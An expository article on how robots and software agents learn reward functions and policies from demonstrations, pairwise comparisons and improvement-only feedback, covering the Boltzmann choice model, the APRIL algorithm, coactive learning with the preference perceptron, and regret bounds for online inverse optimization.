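# Learning from demonstrations and improvement-only human feedback

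## What demonstrations, comparisons and improvements tell a learner

In learning from human feedback, a robot or software agent learns a behaviour from people instead of from hand-written rules. The most familiar kind of feedback is the demonstration, a complete example of the task performed by a person. People often cannot perform the task well, especially when they have to control a robot's joints, but many can still say which of two attempts is better or slightly improve a poor one. Researchers have tried using such comparisons and improvements to replace or supplement demonstrations for robot arms, a walking exoskeleton, web search and language models.

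Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of water from a cabinet down to a table, past a person sitting nearby. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same task, with a coffee mug, as its running example. The arm may tilt the cup so far that it spills, or carry it higher above the table than the person likes. She can help in several ways. She can give a demonstration by taking hold of the arm and guiding it through the whole motion. She can make a pairwise comparison by watching two attempts that the robot has selected and picking one. She can give an improvement judgement by watching a new attempt and saying whether it beats an earlier one. Or she can give a supplied improvement by changing the robot's attempt a little, such as by straightening the cup where it tips most, and handing back the changed version.

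### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

At every moment the arm is in some state (the positions and speeds of its joints and the position of the cup) and takes some action (the forces its motors apply). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete attempt. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function scores behaviour according to what the person wants. The learner cannot observe this score and has to infer it.

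Much of the literature gives the reward a simple form. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) is a list of measurable features of the trajectory, such as how level the cup stayed and how far from the person it passed, and the weights ω state how much each feature matters. The designer supplies the features and the learner looks for the weights. This keeps the problem small, at a price: if the person minds the noise of the motors and noise is not on the list, no amount of feedback will bring it to light.

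A learner can use demonstrations without a reward function. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes behaviour cloning as ordinary supervised learning. Each demonstration supplies pairs of a state and the action the person took there, and an algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The same text lists among its assumptions that the expert acts optimally, while Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the fitting itself needs no such assumption. Both are right, because an algorithm can predict a clumsy person's actions as readily as a skilled one's, but the resulting policy will copy the clumsy person's mistakes. Optimality therefore matters when the policy is meant to perform well.

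Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward instead. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner can then search for a policy that scores well under that function, including in situations that no demonstration covered. If the person moves to the other side of the table, for example, a level cup still earns the same reward. Rawat and Rust describe a very large application of the method, a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

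Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A trivial example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every demonstration optimal. Rawat and Rust show how to construct families of rewards that produce identical behaviour as long as actions keep their effects, but different behaviour once those effects change, as when a cup is fuller or a gripper slips. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy still performs close to the expert as measured by that unknown function. This guarantee is strong when the expert is good, but weak when the expert is struggling to control a seven-jointed arm.

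### Why demonstrations are often far from optimal

A demonstration is near-optimal if it comes close to the best behaviour possible under the person's own reward function. Such demonstrations are hard to give with robot arms. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, point out that the teacher has to give the configuration of the whole arm at each moment, not just the position of the hand, and has to do so consistently in space and time.

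Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, measured how well novices teach a robot arm. Eight people taught it three tasks using hand guidance, a joystick and hand gestures, and the robot then replayed the recordings in the same scenes. When the task was picking up a peg, 88 to 99% of replays succeeded. Wrapping a cable around a fixture was harder, with success rates of 58.1% after hand guidance, 53.1% after the joystick and 48.8% after gestures. The typical failures were slipped grasps, imprecise alignment and incomplete wrapping. The teachers seldom misunderstood the goal, but they often could not get the arm to achieve it. The test was also lenient, since replaying a recording in an unchanged scene requires no generalisation.

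The teaching interface can greatly affect how many demonstrations succeed. In a comparison of three interfaces with ten participants, *DexDirect* (2026) reports 481 successful demonstrations with direct guidance of the arm, against 151 and 28 with two teleoperation systems in the same time. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices who steered a robot hand succeeded in 441 of 600 trials when the display emphasised only the thumb and index finger, against 320 when it showed the hand's real shape. But demonstrations made with the thumb-and-finger display produced the weakest policies of the novice groups under one learning method and the strongest under another, which observed the scene differently. The demonstrations that look best to a person are therefore not always the most useful to a given algorithm. Collecting more demonstrations does not guarantee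 quality either. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, still contains suboptimal ones.

Better interfaces would not help with people's habits and biases. Bıyık and colleagues cite experiments in which people making risky choices were consistently too cautious or too bold, depending on what they stood to gain or lose, even when this was against their own interests.

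People may also prefer behavior that differs from their own. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in cars with four styles, one of which was, unknown to them, their own. Overall, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was theirs, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The effect varied with the situation, and in one lane-changing task the average preference was reversed. The sample was small and the simulator did not move. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a moving simulator, in which 32 people completed the drives. It also found a preference for a more passive style, and could not confirm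 that people like a car that imitates their own driving. A car that learned from a perfect record of how these people drive would still learn the wrong style.

### The Boltzmann model of a noisy choice

To learn from imperfect people, an algorithm needs some account of how their behaviour relates to their reward function. The usual one is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward):

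P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C

The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks better options over worse ones. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. When β is small, she often ignores even large differences in reward. The formula depends only on the product of β and reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

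Jeon and colleagues derive the model by assuming that a person's average reward is within some margin of the best possible; a wider margin gives a smaller β. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person chooses perfectly, but her behaviour looks random because an observer cannot see everything that influences her.

For example, suppose the arm has only four possible trajectories, in which the cup stays level or tilts and passes far from the person or near her. The learner starts with three equally likely guesses about her reward function: she gives two points only for a level cup, two points only for distance, or two points for each. Let β be 1.

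If she demonstrates the level, far trajectory, the option set contains all four trajectories. The formula gives this choice a probability of 0.44 under each of the first two guesses and 0.78 under the third. If she instead picks the level, far trajectory over the tilted, far one in a comparison, the set contains only those two, and the probabilities under the three guesses are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.88. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each guess by the probability of her choice under that guess, then rescales the results to add up to one.

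| What the learner observes | Only a level cup matters | Only distance matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Demonstration: level, far | 27% | 27% | 47% |
| Comparison: level, far beats tilted, far | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Demonstration: tilted, far (β = 1) | 10% | 73% | 17% |
| Demonstration: tilted, far (β = 0.25) | 26% | 42% | 32% |

The comparison gives information only about the feature on which the two attempts differ. Both attempts passed far from the person, so the comparison cannot separate the first guess from the third. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. Comparing two routes to the same goal gives information about the rug but not the goal, while a demonstration gives information about both. Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between two options can convey at most one bit, the information in a single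 yes-or-no answer.

The last two rows show the opposite danger, where the person wanted a level cup but her hand slipped. At β = 1 the learner nearly concludes that she does not mind a tilt. A lower β reduces this error, but it would equally weaken what the learner infers from a good demonstration. It also offers little protection against a habit. If she tips the cup in ten demonstrations in a row, the middle guess reaches 94% even at β = 0.25, because the model assumes that slips are independent and so takes ten identical ones as evidence of a preference.

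Part of the trouble is that the learner assumes she chose among all four trajectories, when she may only have been skilled enough at steering the arm to produce the two tilted ones. Jeon and colleagues call such unstated option sets risky for this reason. In a comparison, the learner is given the exact options.

### Two forms of improvement-only feedback

Improvement judgements and supplied improvements both rest on one inequality, that the person's reward is higher for one trajectory than for another. In a judgement, the learner produces both trajectories and the person says which is better, whereas in a supplied improvement the person produces the better one. Jain and colleagues, who use supplied improvements, stress that the user never shows the robot the best trajectory or gives a score. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, similarly define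 corrective feedback as a changed piece of behaviour that only has to be better than the original.

The learner should treat the change only as evidence that the person prefers the new version to the old one. Suppose the robot carried the cup tilted along the near route, and the person straightened the cup but didn't change the route. If the learner treats her change as a demonstration, meaning a choice of the best of all four trajectories, it assigns a 73% probability to her not caring about distance. If it treats the change as a choice between the old and new versions, that probability is 39%, the same as the probability that she cares about both features. The second interpretation is right because she corrected only the tilt, which doesn't show whether she cares about distance.

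An improvement from a person still gives the learner information that a judgement doesn't, because the change suggests a direction to look in. That direction can be wrong. Losey and colleagues found that people who push a robot arm to correct one thing often disturb another. Someone straightening a cup, for example, may also move it closer to somebody's face.

Neither form shows how large the gain was. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person approves a new attempt that is two points better 88% of the time, and one that is a tenth of a point better 52% of the time. Many answers could therefore reveal the size of the gain, but a single yes looks the same in both cases. Both forms also leave unknown how far away the best trajectory still is. The theory of coactive learning, in which users return improvements round after round, assumes that each improvement closes at least a certain fraction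 of that distance, a condition called α-informative feedback.

Judging an attempt takes less skill than demonstrating the task, though the burden on people should be measured, not assumed. The learner also has to generate every new attempt itself. If the person says five times in a row that a new attempt is no better than the earlier one, the learner can't tell from those answers whether the earlier attempt is close to the best possible or the search is in the wrong place.

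## Judging whether the latest attempt is the best so far: the APRIL algorithm

A robot swarm is a group of small, cheap robots that work together, for example to explore a building or dock with one another to form a larger machine. Someone watching a swarm can usually tell whether it did better than on its last attempt, but would find it much harder to say what any single robot should have done.

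Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), explain why the usual kinds of teaching fail for swarm robots. The goal is defined for the whole swarm, so nobody knows what score one robot deserves for turning left at a wall. Nobody can demonstrate what one robot should do either, because a person can hardly imagine sensing the world through a few infrared sensors and usually doesn't know what the individual robot should do. The problem is like designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a goal. Simulators are of limited help, because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm and manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another.

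### The training loop

The 2011 method repeats four steps. The robot makes an attempt, the expert ranks it, the algorithm fits a score that agrees with her rankings, and the robot searches for a new policy that does well on that score. The expert places each attempt in a ranking of all the earlier ones, which is more work than it sounds: a complete ranking of 39 attempts contains about 154 bits of information, as much as 154 yes-or-no answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cut this down to one improvement judgement per attempt. The expert says only whether the latest attempt beats the best one so far, so 39 attempts take 38 answers. (The name stands for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning.)

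The policy is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and its behaviour depends on a few dozen or a few hundred numerical parameters. When Akrour and colleagues tried to learn the expert's score directly from these parameters, using a simulated robot in a maze, the robot learned very little. A tiny change in one parameter can decide whether the robot turns left or right at an obstacle, and so where it spends the rest of the attempt. The expert judges only behaviour, which can differ completely between two networks with nearly identical parameters.

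The algorithm therefore describes each attempt by what the robot sensed and did. It groups similar combinations of sensor and motor values into clusters and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each. With three clusters, a robot that spent 70% of an attempt crossing open floor, 20% following a wall and 10% stuck in a corner would have the description (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). This description requires no knowledge of the task. It can grow as the robot discovers new situations, because every earlier attempt gets a zero for a new cluster. But it loses a lot of information, because it ignores the order of events and short-range sensors give the same readings everywhere far from a wall.

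The score is a weighted sum of these fractions, w · u, where u describes the attempt and w holds the weights. To find w, the algorithm uses a standard ranking method, the support vector machine:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · (better attempt in pair i) − w · (worse attempt in pair i) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The goal is to find the smallest weights that score each preferred attempt at least one point higher than the other attempt in its pair. Each ξᵢ measures how far a pair falls short of that margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short.

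With a fitted score, the simulated robot in the maze reached its target after 39 attempts on average, compared with 140 when the search used only the rankings. The score helps because the robot can discard unpromising policies without showing them to anyone. But the score gives the robot no reason to explore, because a cluster that no attempt has visited has a weight of zero. The 2011 method added a bonus for attempts that differed from earlier ones. APRIL replaced that bonus with an estimate of how useful the next answer would be.

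### Choosing the next attempt

After a handful of answers, many different weight vectors still agree with everything the expert has said. Call this set of remaining hypotheses W. Let u* be the best attempt so far and u a candidate for the next one. If the robot shows u, the expert picks the better of the two and the robot keeps it. Under a hypothesis w, the robot ends up with the larger of w · u and w · u*. Averaging over all the remaining hypotheses gives the expected utility of selection:

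EUS(u) = E[max(w · u, w · u*)], with w ranging over W

The candidate splits W into a set W⁺, in which u beats u*, and a set W⁻, in which it does not. The average then splits too:

EUS(u) = P(W⁺) × E[w · u | W⁺] + P(W⁻) × E[w · u* | W⁻]

The expected utility of u* by itself is the same whichever candidate the robot considers. Subtracting it leaves

P(W⁺) × E[w · u − w · u* | W⁺]

which is the chance that the candidate is an improvement, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it is one. A cautious variation with a 50% chance of gaining one point is worth 0.5. A bold one with a 10% chance of gaining eight points is worth 0.8, so the robot shows the bold one. The formula charges nothing for a failure, since the robot can always go back to u*. That is reasonable for a toy car in a simulator, but less so for a machine that a bad attempt could damage.

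Akrour and colleagues took this criterion from Viappiani and Boutilier's earlier work on online recommendation. Computing it exactly for a robot is infeasible because W is a region in a space with many dimensions. APRIL instead fits the support vector machine twice for each candidate u, once as if u had won and once as if it had lost. Each fitted w approximates the average over its half of W, and the ease of the fit gives a rough estimate of that half's probability. Akrour and colleagues found that this method approximates the exact criterion well on artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, however, the approximation gets worse and choosing candidates at random becomes more competitive. The approximation also lacks the exact criterion's optimality guarantees.

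### How much one answer tells

Suppose that the learner's hypotheses give a new attempt a probability p of being better. If the expert never errs, her answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An answer carries 1 bit on average when the chance of improvement is 50%, and about 0.47 bits when it is 10%. In the second case, a "yes" rules out 90% of the hypotheses and carries 3.3 bits, but nine times out of ten the answer is "no", which rules out only 10% of them and carries 0.15 bits. About seven of these "no" answers narrow the hypotheses as much as one answer when the chance is 50%.

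The last two columns of the table suppose that the expert gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| Chance that the new attempt is better | Bits per answer, no errors | Bits per answer, 10% errors | Share of "better" verdicts that are true, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8% |

Training progresses down the rows of this table. If a robot made attempts at random, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. A robot that learns can do better than this for a while, but the better its best attempt becomes, the fewer policies could surpass it. Late in training, the expert mostly watches attempts that don't improve on the best so far, and each of her answers provides little information.

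A learner could get more information from each answer by choosing its questions for that purpose, as some later methods do. This isn't obviously better for APRIL, because Akrour and colleagues want an accurate score only as a means to a competent policy. Learning which of two bad attempts the expert prefers may provide a full bit of information without helping the learner find a better policy.

### Two simulated tests

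Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems and averaged the results over 101 runs. In the mountain car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill within 1,000 time steps, and the policy network has 37 parameters. In the cancer treatment problem, a policy with 397 parameters sets the drug dose each month for 12 months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity.

The experiments compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning method, which received an expert trajectory at the start. That method found an optimal policy after an average of 7 iterations for the mountain car and 2 for the cancer problem. APRIL caught up after about 15 judgements on both. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on the mountain car within the iterations tested, and it also stayed far behind on the cancer problem.

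The iteration counts do not measure human effort, because inverse reinforcement learning got all of its human input, a solution to the task, before the first iteration. APRIL received at most 15 bits of human input. A person who can solve the task may well find one demonstration less trouble than 15 judgements. But APRIL's result is impressive when the person can't solve the task and so can't demonstrate a solution.

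In both problems the expert was a simulated teacher, a program that compared attempts by a fixed rule, and the results would be more impressive if a person had done the judging. On the mountain car, the better attempt was the one that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. On the cancer problem, it was the one with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. Such a program can distinguish 150 time steps from 151, keeps an exact record of the best attempt and always judges the same pair the same way. The tests show that so few bits can be enough, but they don't show whether people can supply them reliably.

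### When the verdict is wrong

If the expert mistakenly calls an attempt worse, the robot loses one good attempt. Mistakenly calling an attempt better does more damage, because all later attempts are then compared with an inferior one. Suppose the best attempt so far deserves 8 points and the expert wrongly prefers one that deserves 6. The next attempt deserves 7, and she correctly says that it beats the 6. The learner then concludes that the 7 is better than the 8, and she can't correct this because the robot no longer shows her the 8. The table shows that such mistakes can be common. If 10% of attempts are real improvements and the expert errs 10% of the time, half of the attempts she calls better are not.

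Assuming a constant error rate is a simplification, because people err most when two attempts are nearly equal. Mistakes in these cases do little harm, but near-ties become more common at the end of training, when real improvements are scarce.

APRIL's designers expected some wrong answers but did nothing to handle them, reasoning that with few answers and many clusters, some set of weights would always fit. This keeps the algorithm running, but fitting a wrong answer produces the wrong weights.

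Trials on real robots changed their minds. In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, reported that errors "cannot be discarded" and added a noise model. Let z be the true difference in utility between the new attempt and the best so far. If z is larger than some threshold δ in either direction, the expert answers correctly. Within the threshold, the probability that she says "better" rises in a straight line:

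P("better") = ½ + z / (2δ), for −δ ≤ z ≤ δ

The robot doesn't know δ, so it treats every value between 0 and a maximum M as equally likely. It does this separately for each answer, so that one careless answer doesn't reduce its trust in the others. Averaged over δ, the probability that she answers "better" is about 67% for an improvement of M/10 and about 92% for an improvement of M/2. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this model treats errors on differences larger than M as impossible. A single such error would permanently rule out the true weights, so the designer has to set M high.

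The method was tested on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After each attempt of 80 time steps, the expert activated the e-puck's front sensors for "better", the rear ones for "worse" and the side ones for "neither". In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers. In one run, the expert wrongly favoured an attempt in which the robot had spent much less time at the target. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the policy got worse, but it recovered one iteration later.

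This is the best evidence that the loop can still succeed after an attempt is wrongly judged the best so far, but it is weak. It comes from one error in five runs of an easy task with 16 states, and the researchers themselves acted as the experts. On a simulated grid with 25 states, only 75% of runs reached the target behaviour after 60 answers, which the researchers attribute mainly to a crude approximation in the software.

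In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) then tested what happens when the algorithm underestimates the expert's competence. They gave a simulated user one value of M and had the algorithm assume either the same value or a larger one, with a larger value meaning a less competent user. The user's real competence mattered most. More surprisingly, a user whom the algorithm underestimated made more mistakes than an equally competent user whom it judged correctly. An algorithm that underestimates the user learns less from each answer, so it keeps showing her poor attempts that are hard to tell apart, and she makes more errors comparing them.

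The experiment never let the algorithm assume a smaller M than the user really had, so we can't conclude from it that a robot should trust its teacher. It did not test what happens when the algorithm overestimates a careless teacher's reliability, which is when a false record would do the most harm.

The improved method needed about 30 answers on the 25-state grid, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright with a 210-parameter policy, and only 2 to balance a pole on a cart. A Nao humanoid robot learned to reach a target posture after 10 answers when the problem had 13 states and 24 when it had 20. These counts were low largely because the descriptions of behaviour were compact. The pole problem used nine features, one of them close to the balanced position, so the learner had little left to discover.

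### Later uses of best-so-far comparisons

*Interactive Robot Education* notes that keeping the best attempt so far as the fixed reference halves the viewing, because the expert already knows one of the two attempts. But she has to compare the new attempt with her memory of the old one, and the most useful pair may not include the best attempt. If the reference is the attempt with the highest expected utility and the expert makes no errors, a theoretical result guarantees that the resulting question has at least 75% of the value of the best possible question. The best attempt so far usually comes close to having the highest expected utility, but this is not guaranteed.

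Later work supports the selection criterion. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended it to questions with more than two options and proved that, when answers contain no errors, it picks the question that would be optimal if it were the last one. With Boltzmann-type errors, the loss for a two-option question is at most about 0.28/β, where β is the reliability parameter from the previous section. They also explain why it is worth showing the incumbent again. When the only available data are comparisons, a known good option is the best one to compare a new option against. A popular rival method tends to leave a well-tested favourite out of its questions, because measuring it again seems pointless. In their experiments, the rival did about as well at first but then stalled, while the expected-utility criterion kept improving.

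Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), applied best-so-far comparisons to neural-network reward models. If C beats B and B had beaten A, their algorithm adds "C beats A" to the training data without asking the person. On average, N answers yield almost 2N pairs, and the person views N + 1 attempts instead of 2N. Compared with ordinary pairs, this raised the average reward by 29.0% on simulated walking tasks and the success rate by 25.0% on simulated manipulation tasks. The extra pairs contain no new information, though, and APRIL doesn't need to add them, because any weights that satisfy the two original answers also satisfy the third. Sequential ranking also assumes consistent answers, so one wrong answer would spread to every pair inferred from it.

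In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) says that preference-based methods using deep neural networks need 500 or more answers, orders of magnitude more than the earlier methods. He points out that they mostly draw their questions from a store of past attempts, whereas APRIL generated a new attempt for each question. Generating a new attempt requires solving a reinforcement learning problem after each answer, which is slow and unreliable with large networks. He adds that most of the research still relies on simulated users.

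Recent theoretical work is again studying which comparisons to ask people to make. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found that existing exploration rules for training language models tend to collect uninformative comparisons. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select batches of informative pairs, which several people can judge at the same time. Best-so-far judgements can't be batched this way because each question depends on the previous verdict.

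Other researchers ask for more than one bit of feedback at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in an expert evaluation, an interface for comparing groups of attempts elicited 86.7% more preferences than one for comparing pairs. But Lee, Yi and Oh note in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that in earlier theory on rankings, richer answers did not improve the guarantees and could even worsen them.

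Feedback in language can also convey more than one bit. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), the robot shows a single attempt and the person says how to improve it, for example by moving farther from the stove. As with an improvement judgement, she indicates that one version is better than another, but she also tells the robot which version to try. Her choice to mention the stove rather than something else also suggests that the distance from it matters most.

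## Supplying a slightly better answer: web search and coactive learning

When a search engine shows a user the results A, B, C and D and she clicks only on B and D, her clicks suggest that she would have preferred the ranking B, D, A, C. Without meaning to teach the search engine anything, she has given it a ranking that is probably better than the one it showed her, though unlikely to be the best possible, because she looked at only a few pages.

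Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed a theory of learning from this kind of feedback in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) and extended it in *Coactive Learning* (2015). The main algorithm and its guarantee had already appeared in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011). Their other examples are a customer who gets a film recommendation but rents a different film after browsing, and a reader who corrects a few phrases in a machine translation. Other researchers have since applied the idea to robot arms and edited text.

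Unlike the expert in APRIL, who only judged the robot's attempts, the user in coactive learning produces the second answer herself.

### Regret and α-informative feedback

Learning proceeds in rounds. In round t, the system receives a context x_t, such as a search query, and proposes an answer y_t, such as a ranking. The user returns an answer ȳ_t that she considers better. The best possible answer, which neither of them may ever see, is y*_t. Her utility function U plays the part of the hidden reward function. The average regret after T rounds is

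REG_T = (1/T) × Σ [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

The aim is to bring this close to zero. That would be impossible if the user's improvements could be arbitrarily small, because the system could then stay far from the best answer forever. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore call feedback strictly α-informative if

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α × [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)], with 0 < α ≤ 1

If α is 1/3, every improvement closes at least a third of the gap between the proposal and the best answer. A terrible ranking therefore needs a large improvement, which is easy to find, while a nearly perfect ranking needs only a tiny one.

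Real users sometimes fall short of this, and sometimes they make things worse. A slack term ξ_t accounts for the difference:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) = α × [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t

The slack is positive when the user improves the answer by less than α requires and negative when she improves it by more. The 2015 version allows negative slack, which the 2012 version did not, so large improvements can make up for poor ones. Any behaviour satisfies the equation for some value of ξ_t, so the equation constrains users only when combined with the assumption that the slack is small on average.

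### The preference perceptron

The algorithm assumes linear utility, the same weighted sum of features as in the robot examples, here written U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y). It keeps its own weights w, which start at zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Propose the answer y_t with the highest score w_t · φ(x_t, y).
2. Receive the user's answer ȳ_t.
3. Set w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

Each feature gains weight if the user's answer has more of it than the proposal did, and loses weight if the answer has less. The ordinary perceptron, a classic classification algorithm, makes the same kind of update but needs the correct answer each time, while the preference perceptron needs only a better one. The preference perceptron also has no step size to tune, because multiplying every update by the same number would leave the proposals unchanged.

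For example, suppose there are three options with two features each, A = (3, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (0, 3), and the user's true weights are (1, 2), so her utilities are 3 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The system's weights start at zero, so all three options tie, and it happens to show A. The user doesn't notice C and returns B. She has gained one point out of a possible three, so α = 1/3. The system's weights become B − A = (−1, 1), which give A a score of −3, B a score of −1 and C a score of 3. In the next round the system shows C, the best option, although the user has never returned it.

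No weights make B the single best option. Since B = ⅔A + ⅓C, its score is always two thirds of A's plus one third of C's, so it can't be higher than both. It ties for best only when all three options score the same. An ordinary perceptron that treated B as the correct answer every time would show A, C, A, A, C, A and so on without ever settling, with an average regret of 2.

The preference perceptron found the best option with the wrong weights. It gave the first feature a weight of −1, although the user likes that feature. This does no harm until the options change. Suppose the system next has to choose between C and a new option D = (3, 3), which is worth 9 points to the user. It scores C at 3 and D at 0, so it shows C. The user returns D, and the weights become (2, 1). When the original three options come up again, the system shows A again, the user again returns B, and the weights become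 (1, 2), which happen to match the user's exactly. Usually they would not match, and the theory does not require them to. Low regret means only that the system proposes good answers in the situations that come up, which it can do without knowing exactly what the user wants.

### Why the average regret shrinks

The proof compares two quantities, the length of the learned weight vector and the total improvement that the user has supplied. Write Δ_t for the update φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t), and let R be the greatest length of any feature list. Expanding the square of the updated weights gives

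‖w_{T+1}‖² = ‖w_T‖² + 2 w_T · Δ_T + ‖Δ_T‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the user's answer can't score higher under the current weights than the one the system chose as the highest-scoring. The last term is at most (2R)² = 4R². The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T.

The next step is to multiply the learned weights by the true ones. The learned weights are the sum of all the updates, so

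w* · w_{T+1} = Σ w* · Δ_t = Σ [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

The right-hand side is the total improvement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and hence

Σ [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

So the total improvement grows no faster than √T, and the average improvement per round has to shrink. Each improvement is also at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, apart from slack, so the average gap has to shrink too. Substituting the definition of α-informative feedback and dividing by αT gives the theorem:

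REG_T ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) × Σ ξ_t

With zero slack, the average regret approaches zero at the rate 1/√T. If the slack averages some positive amount, the bound on average regret levels off at that amount divided by α. Jain and colleagues use the same bound for robot trajectories.

In the example with A, B and C, R is 3, the length of w* is √5 and α is 1/3, so the bound is about 40/√T. This is very loose. The regret in any one round is at most 3 points, so the bound is uninformative until round 180, while the true average regret is only 3/T. The proof allows for an update of length 6 in every round, but the example had a single update, of length 1.4.

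The algorithm never uses the number α, which appears only in the analysis. The theorem holds for every α, each with its own slack. A smaller α reduces the slack but divides every term in the bound by a smaller number, so one can look back at a user's behaviour and pick the α that gives the tightest bound. The user doesn't have to improve every answer. If her answers satisfy the condition on average, the same bound holds for the expected regret.

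Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Suppose each query depends on one feature that no other query uses, and there are two possible answers, one with the feature at +1 and one with it at −1. The algorithm can only guess, because even if the user returns the best answer every time, that answer concerns a feature that never comes up again. Let the true weight of each feature be 1/√T or −1/√T, whichever makes the guess wrong. The regret in each round is then 2/√T, which is exactly the upper bound for R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 1.

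### Faster learning when the features stay the same

This construction needs a new feature in every round, whereas a real system usually has a fixed list of features. Shivaswamy and Joachims ended their 2015 article by asking whether better algorithms exist when the number of features, d, is fixed. Such algorithms do exist, and most come from research on a related problem, online inverse linear optimization. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chose, but is never told why.

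Researchers in this field measure total regret, not average regret. For the preference perceptron, the bound on total regret grows like √T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reached d × ln T with an algorithm whose computation per round does not grow with T. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, kept total regret below a constant multiple of d, however many rounds the learner runs. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered this to a multiple of √d, the best possible order, but with an algorithm that has no practical limit on its computing time. A month later, Gupta and colleagues achieved the same order efficiently, with total regret below 13√d when the true weights and all feature lists have length at most 1. AI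 systems found the main proofs in both Cai's and Gupta's papers, and Gupta and colleagues also verified theirs with the proof checker Lean.

The standard version of this problem assumes that the expert always picks the best option, which a coactive user does not. But Cai and colleagues point out that their proof only requires a choice at least as good as the learner's recommendation. The regret in their theorem is then measured against the expert's choice rather than the best option. For strictly α-informative feedback, dividing by α gives a bound against the best option. Gupta and colleagues' bound becomes 13√d/α, compared with 2√T/α for the preference perceptron on the same scale, and is lower after about 40 rounds per feature. A search engine reaches that point quickly, but a person teaching a robot with ten features would have to give about 400 answers first.

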